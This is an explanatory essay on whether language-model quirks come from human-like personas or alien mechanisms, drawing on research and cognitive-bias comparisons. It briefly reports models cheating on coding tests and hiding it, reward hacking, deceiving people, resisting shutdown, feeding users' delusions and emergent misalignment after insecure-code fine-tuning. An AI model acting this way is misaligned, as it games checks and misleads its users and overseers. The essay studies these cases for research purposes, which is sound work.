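# How to decide whether a language model's quirk is human-like or alien

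## The two readings and what is being classified

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers set up a very large collection of adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure tunes them on text until the program predicts well. Because nobody specifies the resulting behaviour in detail, trained models do things that nobody planned. One model, asked why humans crave sugar, wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another, asked whether 3 + 5 equals 8, answered no, apologised, and then answered yes. Unintended behaviour of this sort is a quirk when it is regular enough to measure.

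Researchers disagree about where a language model's quirks come from. On the persona reading, a quirk comes from a human-like character that the model learned from text and is now enacting. On the alien reading, it comes from drives or computations with no close human counterpart. The distinction affects how we predict a model's behaviour. If a model cheats on programming tasks because it is enacting a cynical character, ordinary knowledge of cynical people helps predict what it will do elsewhere. If it cheats because of a learned pull towards high test scores that resembles no human motive, predictions based on that knowledge may be wrong.

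### From text prediction to an assistant

A model receives and produces text in tokens, which are often pieces of words. *A Full Description of an LLM*, part of the online resources for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how this works in Llama 3.1 405B, a large model whose weights Meta has made public. The model has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. Each token in a passage becomes a list of 16,384 numbers, and 126 layers of arithmetic turn these lists into a probability for every token that might come next. A surrounding program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the passage and runs the arithmetic again.

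The model's weights are the numbers that control this arithmetic. A training run's initialization is the set of weights it starts from, which may be random, as Llama's 405 billion were, or inherited from an earlier model. No engineer decided what any single weight should stand for. At each step of training, an algorithm called gradient descent compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Meta ran this procedure over 15.6 trillion tokens.

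A model that has had only this training in prediction is a base model. Developers now build one in several stages, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents all of them for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Next came "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, code and question answering, and then a stage on long documents. The developers deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning in the midtraining data. Such a base model has therefore already been trained on assistant-style text, so its behavior may not show what human writing alone teaches.

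Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. For Olmo 3 it had three parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example replies. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of replies, one better and one worse. In reinforcement learning, it makes its own attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever scored well. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study that followed the Olmo recipe without the reinforcement learning, used 2.1 million example replies and then 150,000 pairs. Imitation can only copy replies that a person or another model has already written, whereas reinforcement learning can in principle build up behaviour that appears nowhere in the training text. That possibility is much of what makes the alien reading plausible.

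Fine-tuning is any further training of an existing model on a smaller body of data. Developers use it to improve products. Researchers also use it to produce quirks on purpose, so they can compare the model before and after.

### The persona reading

The fullest statement of the persona reading is *The Persona Selection Model* by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Their first core claim is that a model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, or personas, because predicting a speech by Barack Obama or a quarrel on a web forum takes some model of the people talking. Their second is that post-training refines one of these personas, which they call the Assistant, and that users of the finished product mostly interact with that persona. Marks and colleagues credit the general idea to earlier writers and present their work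 as an attempt to name it, gather the evidence and draw consequences.

Before post-training was routine, people got help from a base model by giving it a document laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, sometimes with fourteen sample conversations in front, and letting it continue the assistant's lines. A base model does this tolerably well by predicting what a helpful character would write next, just as it would predict the next line of a novel. According to Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account for lay readers, post-training fleshes out this character roughly within the space of existing personas, without changing its basic nature.

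To predict the effect of a training example, we can therefore ask what sort of character would give that reply to that prompt, and expect the Assistant to become more like that character. Marks and colleagues apply this method to emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. Models fine-tuned to insert security holes into code went on to express wishes to harm people. Someone who sabotages code without being asked is more likely than average to be malicious, so the training shifts the Assistant towards malice. When the user's prompt openly asks for insecure code, writing it is no longer a sign of malice, and the broad misbehaviour does not appear. In a milder case, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also began to state that the United States has 38 states, as if it were living in the nineteenth century.

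Marks and colleagues also count behaviour that resembles that of entities in the training text as evidence for their model, and behaviour extremely unlike that of real humans, fictional characters or any other persona as evidence against it. They admit that it is often hard to tell which kind a given behaviour is. They do not count many strange errors, such as miscounting the letters in a word, as evidence against the model, because the network may be simulating a human-like character but lack the ability to do so accurately.

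The persona selection model leaves open how much of a language model's behaviour it covers. The "operating system" view is that the network is a neutral simulator and all goal-directed behaviour belongs to the characters it simulates. The opposite view, named after the shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, is that the network has goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. Between them is the "router" view, in which post-training adds a simple mechanism that chooses which persona to enact. If it chooses whichever persona keeps the user talking, for instance, the result is a drive towards engagement that no single persona has. So a person may accept the persona selection model as a good general account and still classify one quirk as alien.

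### The alien reading, and some doubts about it

Yudkowsky and Soares state the opposing claim in the same online resources, under the heading *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* They write that modern assistants steer in alien directions that only mostly coincide with helpfulness. An observer can learn little from helpful conduct in ordinary use, because a model with a deep wish to help and a model with odd drives that happen to produce help would look alike there. The difference should appear in unusual or high-pressure situations, and they give several examples. A version of Claude cheated on programming tasks, apologised when a user caught it, and went back to cheating where it was harder to spot. ChatGPT fed the delusions of vulnerable users, although the same model will call such conduct harmful when asked about it in the abstract.

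Two analogies support the underlying argument. *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...* describes an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might have acquired a preference for smooth arm movements, bright colours, approving looks from its owner, or a mixture of many such things. All of these produce a red barn during training but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* describes an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a particular bar. She does not get drunk in the process, and her predictions would get worse if she did. By the same reasoning, a network that predicts angry people need not contain anything like anger. Humans share a brain design, so they can predict one another by putting themselves in the other's place, but a language model starts out without that shortcut.

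The actress analogy is a strong argument against the idea that predicting a person turns the predictor into one. It is weaker against the persona selection model, which does not include the claim that the network feels or wants what its characters do. Marks and colleagues could accept the analogy and reply that if the actress always plays her part faithfully, knowing the part is enough to predict her performance. The disagreement is over whether something in the actress other than her part ever changes the performance.

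Joe Carlsmith, who reviewed the book's argument in a 2025 essay shortly before he joined Anthropic, doubts its starting point for several reasons. Natural selection could not make humans aim directly at genetic fitness, because early humans had no concept of it. Language models learn concepts like honesty and helpfulness early, from human text, so those concepts can shape motives that form later. He grants that knowing a concept is different from caring about it, but thinks that having it early makes the human-like outcome more likely. Researchers who look inside models often find representations that people can interpret, although they may be finding only what they know how to look for. And where models have deceived people or resisted shutdown, he sees them mostly pursuing goals that people can recognise, such as finishing the task or protecting an earlier instruction.

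His sharpest complaint is that some people count each bizarre incident as evidence for alien motives but give no weight to the long stretches of sensible conduct, when they should learn from both.

Carlsmith still finds the alien claim plausible. In a December 2025 talk, he read out a model's private reasoning about whether to cheat on a task, which was full of repeated phrases about illusions and marinade, and granted that it is reasonable to sense an alien mind there. He rejects the inference from alien motives to catastrophe, but that is a separate question from how to classify a quirk. Owain Evans, whose research group reported emergent misalignment, is closer to the persona view. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of a conversation with him, his current guess is that most sophisticated goal-directed behaviour in models works through personas, with a possible exception for reward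 hacking, in which a model exploits the way a task is graded.

The two camps disagree partly about how far training data, as opposed to the training process, determines what a model becomes. In a LessWrong discussion of *the persona selection model*, one commenter bet that a model trained on the writings of an extraterrestrial civilisation would have more in common with our models than our models have with us. Both models would write a whole file of code in one pass without tiring, and both would start each session with no memory of the last. Another commenter replied that networks learn different algorithms from different data, so a model trained on English can predict how a human would answer a moral dilemma, but one trained on Klingon texts could not. Both points seem right, but they concern different kinds of behaviour, which is a reason to classify individual quirks rather than models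 in general.

### What makes a quirk testable

A quirk becomes testable when someone can state how often it occurs, which other model it is being compared with, and under what conditions it appears and disappears, which an anecdote alone doesn't establish.

An experiment that Marks and colleagues ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes a rate, a baseline and a condition. They wrote a message in which a user promises one of two tasks depending on a coin flip, and stopped the text just before the result. Heads meant a harmless probability exercise, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" at a rate of 88% and "tails" at a rate of 1%. The baseline is the base model from which Anthropic built Sonnet 4.5, which typically gave each side about 50% in experiments of this kind. The condition is which task went with heads. The researchers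 varied it across 50 versions, which combined five tasks that the model tends to favour with five that it tends to avoid. The model still gave the higher probability to the side with the task it favours when the labels were swapped, so a general tendency to write "heads" more often than "tails" doesn't explain the preference.

The right baseline depends on the claim. A quirk that may have come from post-training should be compared with the base model, and one that may have come from a particular round of fine-tuning should be compared with the model just before that round. Marks made this point in the LessWrong discussion about emergent misalignment. Openly malicious replies are rare even in the affected models, and the finding is only that they are more common than before the fine-tuning. A critic who cites the low absolute rate and a supporter who cites the increase can both be right about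 the data.

A quirk often appears at different rates in different settings. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers fine-tuned models to show a persona in one domain and then measured how often it appeared in others. The rates in the training domain and the other domains often followed a straight line after a probit transform, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) adds that a trained behaviour may spread well beyond its training context or stay close to it, and that describing the trait in the training prompts can reduce the spread. A useful description of a quirk therefore gives rates across a range of settings, including some where the quirk is absent.

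Measuring a quirk well does not settle how to classify it. Marks and colleagues offer three explanations of the coin-flip result, and the measurements fit all of them. The network may have taken on preferences of its own that mirror the Assistant's. It may have learned to write stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would like. Or the Assistant's traits may have spread to the other characters the network simulates, including the user.

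### Content, mechanism and route

The phrase "human-like or alien" conflates three questions. The content question is what the quirk expresses and whether a person or a familiar character would express it. The mechanism question is what computation produces the behaviour and what that computation responds to. The route question is how training produced the quirk.

Much of the dispute comes from people answering different questions. Marks and colleagues count it as evidence for personas that a Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Yudkowsky and Soares count it as evidence of a strikingly inhuman psychology that a chatbot described a holiday with its ex-wife. In both cases, the model said something a person might say, since people wear blazers and have ex-wives. Yudkowsky and Soares are struck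 that a machine said it at all, so they are judging what produced the sentence rather than its content.

Even in a simple system, different mechanisms can produce the same content. Marks and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which developers train a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might do this by simulating a knowledgeable character, Alice, who lies. Or it might switch, whenever the Olympics come up, to another character, Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020 and who answers honestly. The denials could be word for word the same, but only in the first case would there be signs of lying to find inside the model.

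The mechanism question needs a sensible level of description. Every language model multiplies large tables of numbers, and no human does, so at that level every quirk is alien and the label doesn't distinguish one quirk from another. Carlsmith argues for judging the high-level behavioural profile of the whole system, since human behaviour also emerges from tangled circuits. A workable compromise is to ask what the behaviour depends on. A mechanism that responds to the meaning of a request, the mood of a conversation or the supposed character of the speaker has a human counterpart, unlike one that responds to how a word is divided into tokens.

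The route by which a model acquired a quirk matters because only some routes involve human examples. Reinforcement learning has taken networks from random weights to superhuman play at chess and Go without any human games, and Marks and colleagues accept that any goal-directedness in such a network cannot come from a persona. A model may also pick up a quirk from another model's output, even when the data has no visible relation to the quirk, an effect known as subliminal learning. But the route does not determine the mechanism, since training on human-written replies can still produce a quirk with a very unhuman trigger.

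A single quirk can be human-like in some respects and alien in others. Suppose, as an invented example, that a cooking assistant mentions its grandmother's kitchen in 12% of its replies about sourdough, while its base model does so in fewer than 1%. The content is human-like. Now suppose that the stories disappear when the user writes "sour dough" with a space, although the question means the same and the answers are otherwise as good. People's memories can depend on a narrow cue, such as a smell or a song, but hardly on a space between two syllables, so the mechanism looks alien. Finally, suppose the developer's records show that writers composed the example replies for post-training and opened several of those about sourdough with a family memory. The quirk then came from ordinary human writing. Investigators who separately examine the content, mechanism and origin can therefore disagree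 about whether the quirk is human-like without any of them being mistaken.

### Human-like compared with whom

"Human-like" is also ambiguous. A model's behaviour may resemble that of real people, fictional characters or earlier chatbots, all of which appear in the training text. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with half a sentence about concealing a secret goal, the model gave its goal as making paperclips. Hardly any real people have that goal, but the paperclip-making machine is a stock character in writing about AI disasters. Marks and colleagues plausibly conclude that the model drew on that character, since nothing in post-training would have rewarded such a goal. They also cite work that found features (recurring patterns in a model's internal numbers) related to chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa that were active during ordinary conversations.

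A persona need not be human. Commenters in the LessWrong discussion mention the Tooth Fairy and automated weather stations, whose bulletins a model must also learn to predict. A quirk can faithfully imitate something in the training text and still be unlike any person, so a classification should name its comparison group. "Like the robots of science fiction" and "like a tired office worker" both fit the persona selection model, but they lead to different predictions about what the model will do next, and testing those predictions requires different data.

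### How much a result should count

A test result favours one reading over the other to the extent that one reading made the result more probable. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of the result if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true:

likelihood ratio = P(result | persona reading) ÷ P(result | alien reading)

A ratio above 1 favours the persona reading, a ratio below 1 favours the alien reading, and a ratio of exactly 1 favours neither. The updated odds are the prior odds (the odds before the test) multiplied by the ratio.

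Before anyone tried the second spelling, an investigator of the sourdough quirk could have estimated how likely the stories were to survive the added space. Suppose the estimate was 90% under the persona reading, since a character fond of its grandmother should not care about spelling, and 30% under the alien reading. If the stories survived, the likelihood ratio would be 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3, and an investigator who began at even odds should move to 3 to 1, or 75%, for the persona reading. If they disappeared, the ratio would be 0.1 ÷ 0.7, or 1 to 7, and the probability of the persona reading would fall to 12.5%.

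The arithmetic supports Carlsmith's complaint. If one outcome of a test would be evidence for a reading, the other outcome must be evidence against it, though the two need not be equally strong. Here the disappearance of the stories is much stronger evidence than the other outcome. Pleasant, human-sounding conversation does little to distinguish the two readings, because both make it likely and its ratio is therefore close to 1. The persona reading predicts it, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect it too, because developers train hard for that surface behavior.

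The inputs are the weak point. The 90% figure assumes that the model recognises "sour dough" as the same bread. This is an auxiliary assumption, an extra premise that a hypothesis needs before it predicts a particular result. If the assumption is false, the stories could disappear on either reading, so the investigator would have to check whether the model recognises the new spelling before drawing conclusions from the result.

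## Comparing the quirk with human data

The most direct way to find out whether a quirk is human-like is to give people the same task and compare their answers with the model's. An investigator chooses which group of people to test, then gives them and the model the same items under conditions as similar as possible. The investigator then checks, in increasing detail, whether people's answers and the model's shift in the same direction when the task changes, whether they shift by the same amount, and whether people and the model get the same items wrong in the same way.

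A match is stronger evidence at each step. An effect usually has only two possible directions, so a mechanism with nothing in common with human psychology would still match people about half the time. Even if the persona reading guaranteed a match, the likelihood ratio would be only 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. Matching the size of an effect by chance is much less likely, and missing the same dozen questions out of a hundred by chance is less likely still.

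### The same direction, different errors

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 models with public weights on text versions of 13 psychology tasks and compared each result with human data from the task's source study. In one task, the n-back, the participant reads a series of letters and reports whether the current letter matches the one two places earlier. People sometimes mistakenly report a match for a lure, a letter that appeared recently but not two places earlier. Like people, the models made this mistake more often with lures than with other non-matching letters. But they also reported a match for about a third of those other letters, which people rarely do.

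The Stroop task gave a similar result. The participant names a colour while ignoring a written word, which may name a different colour. When the word and colour conflict, people lose about 5 percentage points of accuracy, but the models lost 37.

| Measure in Hou and colleagues | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| N-back: reports a match for an ordinary letter | 7.1% | 32.8% |
| Stroop: correct, no conflict | 97.6% | 92.6% |
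| Stroop: correct, conflict | 92.5% | 55.5% |
| Stroop: answers with the word itself, conflict | 4.2% | 37.6% |
| Repeats nine digits in order | 32.7% | 75.0% |
| Repeats three digits backwards | 96.1% | 61.1% |

The model column averages over very different systems. The nine largest models, with 27 billion weights or more, still reported too many matches in the n-back, but their average Stroop gap was small and statistically uncertain. An investigator therefore needs to compare human data with results from the particular model that showed the quirk, rather than rely on a general finding about language models. A bigger model isn't necessarily more human-like. On seven of the 13 tasks, more than 70% of the models were over one standard deviation (a measure of the spread among people) from the human average, and that distance did not shrink consistently with size.

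A model may also differ from people because it cannot do the task at all. Hou and colleagues checked for this by repeating the comparison with only the models that met a minimum standard on each task. In a false-memory task, people study a list of related words and later misremember another related word as having been on it. The gap between people and models was 29 percentage points for all the models. For those that met the standard it was 6 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The excess of false matches in the n-back remained even among the models that met the standard. The standard was low, though, and 19 of the 32 models that met it on the n-back were still not much better than guessing.

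### Measuring whether the errors coincide

Counting shared errors is not enough, because two parties who are usually right will agree on most items however different they are. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compared image-recognition networks with people, corrected for this with a measure called error consistency. Two parties agree on an item if both are right or both are wrong. The measure, written as the Greek letter kappa, removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

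κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often we would expect a person and a model to agree if their errors were independent. Suppose each answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. By chance, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the questions and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Each has then missed 20 questions, 12 of them the same. Chance would give 4 shared misses and complete overlap would give 20, so a kappa of 0.5 is halfway between the two.

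A model's agreement with people should be judged against people's agreement with each other, which falls short of a kappa of 1. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of visual grouping, compared ten people with each other in pairs. The average kappa over the 45 pairs was 0.489, and single pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. On that task, a model with an average kappa of about 0.49 against individual people would agree with them as much as they agree with each other. The same target should not be used when comparing a model with the average of all ten people, because an average may be easier to match than one erratic individual.

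This ceiling applies only to one task and one group of people, so investigators have to measure it each time. *LAION-C* (2025), a test of image recognition, reported kappas of 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people and interpreted them as a sign that models and people still behave quite differently. The size of that difference depends on how well the people in the test agreed with each other.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) shows that kappa also depends on whether the two parties are equally accurate. Suppose the person still scores 80% but the model scores 95%, and the person misses every item the model misses. They agree on 85% of the items against a chance level of 77%, so kappa is only 0.35. If the model makes no errors, kappa is 0, or undefined if the person makes none either. Pairs of people tend to have similar accuracies, so they can reach a higher kappa than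 a person paired with a very strong model. An investigator can allow for this by calculating the highest kappa that the two accuracies permit, or by choosing items on which the model is about as accurate as people are.

Kappa counts a person and a model as agreeing when both miss a question, even if their wrong answers differ, so the investigator also has to compare the answers themselves. Many quirks don't involve correct or incorrect answers. For a moral choice or a preference, the investigator can compare how often people and the model choose each option on each item. *CogGym* (2026), a collection of experiments from 100 papers, singles out questions without an answer key as especially valuable for studying human-likeness.

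### Matching scores, different mistakes

*Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) compares 50 people and nine models on ten memory tasks. In the digit-span task, participants repeat increasingly long lists of digits. People managed 6.88 digits on average, while every model repeated lists of up to 20 without a mistake. Telling the models to simulate a human participant made no difference on this task, and reminding them that people have limited memories helped only a few of them perform more like people.

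If a model doesn't forget list items the way people do, that is only weak evidence against the persona reading. The whole list stays in the model's input while it answers, so a model can take on a human character without acquiring the limits of human memory. Human-like forgetting would follow from the persona reading only if we also assume that the network can reproduce those limits when it plays the part.

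The researchers then limited each model to four short notes, roughly the number of chunks that psychologists think people can hold in mind, and made it answer from the notes alone. The models' scores became much more like people's. On a scale where 1 means that the human and model scores have identical distributions, one model's similarity on digit span rose by 0.61.

The reminder about memory and the notes both raised the similarity score, but the models' mistakes were still unlike human ones, and the two methods missed the human pattern in opposite directions. When people got a list wrong, their answer had the right number of digits 55% of the time. The figure was 87% for models given only the reminder, because they tended to reproduce the full list with one or two wrong digits in the middle. Models with notes often cut the list short. After one wrong digit, people got the next one wrong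 71% of the time, compared with 56% for models with only the reminder and 94% for those with notes.

### Matching mistakes

People and models resemble each other much more closely in everyday reasoning. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, asked 142 people and 46 models to complete very short stories with the likelier of two words. In one story, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either "warmer" or "colder". The right answer is "colder", but both people and models often miss it. Overall, people were right 71% of the time. Across 22 combinations of topic and question format, people's accuracy correlated at 0.89 with how strongly the best-fitting model, Gemma 4 12B, favoured the right word. The match was weaker for individual stories, but in 15 of the 22 combinations the model agreed with individual participants as well as they agreed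 with each other.

People's errors are worth matching only if they are more than lapses of attention. To test this, Studdiford and Lupyan tested a second group of 70 people and, later in the session, repeated some of the questions each person had missed. A person who had missed a question the first time was far more likely to miss it again. The researchers also checked whether unusual wording could explain the match, since any system that struggles with rare phrases might then look human-like. The models still predicted people's answers after controlling for how common each three-word sequence was and how probable the text was according to GPT-2, a small early language model.

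Some of the sensitivities that people and models share are very odd. When a story was about coffee on the table, 79% of people correctly answered that it would get colder, but fewer than 1% did when it was about stew. Gemma 4 12B was even more sensitive to such substitutions than people were, and its answers correlated moderately with theirs (0.40). Someone who had seen only the model's answers might well have called this an alien failure of reasoning, which is a good reason to collect human data before calling a quirk alien.

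The researchers also switched off selected attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another. Switching off heads that respond to the particular objects in a story reduced the match between the model's answers and people's much more than switching off heads that respond to relations such as "north of". This is some evidence that the model's human-like answers depend on associations with particular things. Studdiford and Lupyan argue that human reasoning works in a similar way, but they infer this from behaviour, because the same experiment can't be done on people.

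Stronger models matched people less well. DeepSeek-R1 was right 90% of the time and GPT-5.2 87%, and they avoided mistakes that people often made. This may not hold for other tasks, since *CogGym* found no general tendency for superhuman models to be less human-like. It also found that the same model's fit to human data could range from nearly perfect to near chance within a single topic, and vary widely even between experiments from the same paper. A close match on stories about soup is therefore weak evidence about whether a quirk in another task is human-like.

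People and models can also make the same kinds of mistake on different items. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) examines wrong answers to puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. In each puzzle, the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The human answers came from an existing collection with over 1,700 participants. The machine answers came from two models, one of which the researchers ran at three levels of reasoning effort.

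For each wrong answer, the researchers had a language model propose small edits to a program that solves the puzzle correctly, and they kept any edited program that produced exactly that wrong answer. They found such a program for about half of the human errors and for 51% to 63% of the model errors, depending on the model setting. Judging by these programs, people and models seem to go wrong in similar ways, by adopting rules that are too simple or that fit only some of the examples. The most common error for both is using the wrong feature, such as picking the rightmost object when the rule is about the rarest one.

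LeGris and colleagues then trained classifiers to tell from these programs whether a person or a model had made the error. A classifier's score was how often it would rank a random model error as more machine-like than a random human error, so guessing scores 0.5. The classifiers scored 0.65 to 0.69 overall and 0.68 to 0.77 on the two model settings that were less accurate than people. They scored only 0.57 to 0.63 on the two settings that were more accurate than people, which was not reliably better than guessing.

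A classifier that fails to separate two groups may just be a poor classifier. These classifiers used counts of the operations that each edit added or removed, and had no information about the many errors that no edited program reproduced. Success is more informative than failure because it identifies a real difference. Models inserted arithmetic into their rules in 10% to 16% of errors, compared with about 5% for people, while people more often skipped a single drawing or recolouring step.

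People and models also found different puzzles hard. Their success rates across the 400 puzzles had a rank correlation of only 0.30 to 0.34, lower than the models' correlations with one another. The models therefore resembled people in how they went wrong but not in which puzzles they got wrong. The classification should include both findings, because either one alone would be misleading.

### Omission bias and yes-no bias

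In moral dilemmas, models show one quirk that people share and another that people mostly lack. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with three samples of people. The samples had 285, 474 and 491 participants, and the first was representative of the United States population.

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from acting more severely than equal harm from doing nothing. It is well known in people, and Cheung and colleagues found a stronger form in the models. The size of the difference depends on the question. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives figures for dilemmas about helping others, such as whether to leave a job that you hate but that benefits many people. People chose the altruistic option about half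 the time, whether or not it required a change. The models also chose it about half the time when it required a change, but 99.25% of the time when it didn't. Because the models had a large bias on these questions and people had almost none, "an amplified human bias" is a fair description of the overall results but not of the results for every type of dilemma.

The yes-no bias is a tendency to give the same answer to a question and to its opposite. Someone who answers "no" to both "Would I be wrong to do this?" and "Would I be wrong not to?" may have a consistent view, but a strong lean towards "no" across many such pairs means the wording determines the advice. According to 404 Media, rewording shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

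People have omission bias but not yes-no bias, yet the way Llama 3.1 acquired the two complicates calling the first human-like and the second alien. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the chatbot version had both biases, while the version with pretraining alone and a version further trained on data from psychology experiments had neither. Learning from human text was therefore not enough to give Llama even omission bias. Chatbot training may have made the model enact an unusually cautious adviser, or it may have rewarded inaction directly and produced a bias that happens to resemble a human failing. Comparing the model with people does not show which explanation is right.

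A yes-no bias can be a pull towards a verdict, a word or a position on the page, and it helps to know which. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, varied the three separately. Huang asked ten models about 20 dilemmas, using either "approve" or "oppose" in the question and printing either "yes" or "no" first. In other versions, neutral labels such as A and B replaced "yes" and "no". On a scale from −1 to +1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a total bias of −0.91. A pull towards the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and a pull towards the option printed last for −0.21. Its pull towards either verdict was close to zero.

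A cautious character would withhold approval, but this model tended to answer "no" even when "no" meant approval. That looks much more like a mechanism without a human counterpart. Survey researchers have long known that wording and order affect people's answers too, but the size of the effect in this model seems alien.

GPT-5.6-Luna, one of the newer models, had the reverse pattern when it ran without reasoning. Its total bias was only −0.08, so it would have passed an ordinary check with reversed questions, but it had a pull of +0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, whatever label that verdict carried. An agreeable character might behave like this, although Huang warns against reading it as flattery because the questions contain no opinion for the model to agree with. Huang did not set out to compare models with people, so it remains open whether people have the same pull.

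*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily omission bias can be confused with a bias toward the word "no". Its benchmark presents each of 218 dilemmas in two forms. In one form of a dilemma about an injured deer, a friend is waiting for your word before putting the deer out of its misery, and the question is whether you will tell the friend to go ahead. In the other, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether you will intervene. A model that answers "no" both times has chosen inaction twice, with opposite results for the deer, and Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias. The rate ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55.0% for Gemma 3 12B. But inaction is "no" in both forms, so a model that merely favoured the word "no" would get the same score. No people answered these dilemmas, so we can't tell from the rates alone whether a model is more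 or less biased than a person.

### How the comparison goes wrong

A model may reproduce a famous human result because it has read about the experiment. Hou and colleagues note that their published materials may be in the training data and that they did not test for this. Huang considers such exposure plausible for the moral dilemmas. A model that has read about a trick may imitate the people who fell for it, or it may have learned the right answer and so avoid a mistake it would otherwise have made.

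If a model may have seen the test items in training, the usual remedy is to write new items with the same structure and see whether the effect persists. Studdiford and Lupyan did something similar with stories that differed only in one object, such as a phone or a jar. Cheung and colleagues avoided textbook dilemmas in their third study by adapting posts from an internet forum, but the original posts may also be in the training text.

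Unequal conditions are harder to remove. In the n-back data that Hou and colleagues used, people worked against the clock, while the models had no time limit and could consult all the earlier letters. No people took the text versions, so any difference between people and models might come from the change of format. It is best to give people exactly what the model receives, or as close to it as possible. Investigators should also record how much reasoning a model did as well as how much they requested, because when Huang asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 for a low level of reasoning, it did none on 96.5% of occasions.

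The labels on the answers can create or hide a quirk. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral choices, and concluded that earlier comparisons with people did not stand. A preference for a label can also look like timidity, a human trait. Hou and colleagues used a task where the participant classifies strings of letters and then bets one or two sweets on each answer. Gemma 3 27B classified 86.7% of the strings correctly but always made the low bet. When the researchers replaced the amounts with the letters A and B and swapped which letter meant which bet, 30 of 51 models kept choosing the same letter at least 90% of the time, so most of the constant betting was a preference for a label.

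Investigators can avoid much of this by letting the model answer in its own words. In Huang's study, models described their decisions freely, and judge models from two developers then recorded each decision. The judges agreed on 99.3% of the answers.

The choice of items can also exaggerate a difference between models and people. Lee and colleagues kept only the dilemmas on which a language model gave conflicting answers when it played philosophers from five schools. Across the eight models they tested, the rate of omission bias averaged about 30% on those dilemmas, compared with about 17% on a random sample from the full pool. Selecting dilemmas this way is sensible for finding a weakness, but comparing the higher figure with people's answers to ordinary dilemmas would overstate the gap, so people have to answer the same selected dilemmas.

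Finally, the comparison depends on which people are chosen. Wang and colleagues recruited native English speakers in the United States who had already completed more than 100 online studies. That group is reasonable for a memory test but cannot represent people in general. Individuals also differ so much, with kappas between people ranging from 0.150 to 0.812 in a group of only ten, that an investigator who chose the comparison after seeing the results could support almost any conclusion.

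Whether a quirk seems human-like can depend on which people the model is compared with. Suppose the cooking assistant mentions its grandmother's kitchen in 12% of its replies about sourdough, while food bloggers mention a grandmother in 15% of their posts about sourdough and professional bakers do so in 1% of their answers to customers. The quirk would be ordinary for a blogger but bizarre for a baker. If the model's persona is a professional adviser, the bakers are the proper comparison, and the bloggers are relevant only if someone proposes that the model is enacting a blogger. Researchers should make that proposal, and state what rate would count as a match, before counting the mentions.

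## Testing whether the quirk depends on tokenization

Comparing the model with people does not show what in the prompt triggered the quirk. The trigger may be how the tokenizer, the program that converts text into tokens, split the words, which would make the quirk's mechanism look alien. To test this, an investigator changes the split while keeping the meaning, then changes the meaning while keeping the split.

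### How a tokenizer splits words and numbers

Most current tokenizers use byte pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes. It starts from single bytes, the units in which computers store text (an English letter takes one). It then repeatedly joins the two neighbouring units that occur together most often in a sample of text, and adds each joined pair to the vocabulary. Common words usually end up as one token and rarer words as several. The splits depend on frequency and often ignore syllables. Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with public weights, receives "undeclared" as "unde", "cl" and "ared". Llama 3.1 receives the number 1000000 as "100", "000" and "0", because its tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left.

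The model gets only an identification number for each token, and the number for "ared" doesn't show that the token has four letters. A person can look at the word and count its letters, but the model has to have learned the spelling of its tokens from other text.

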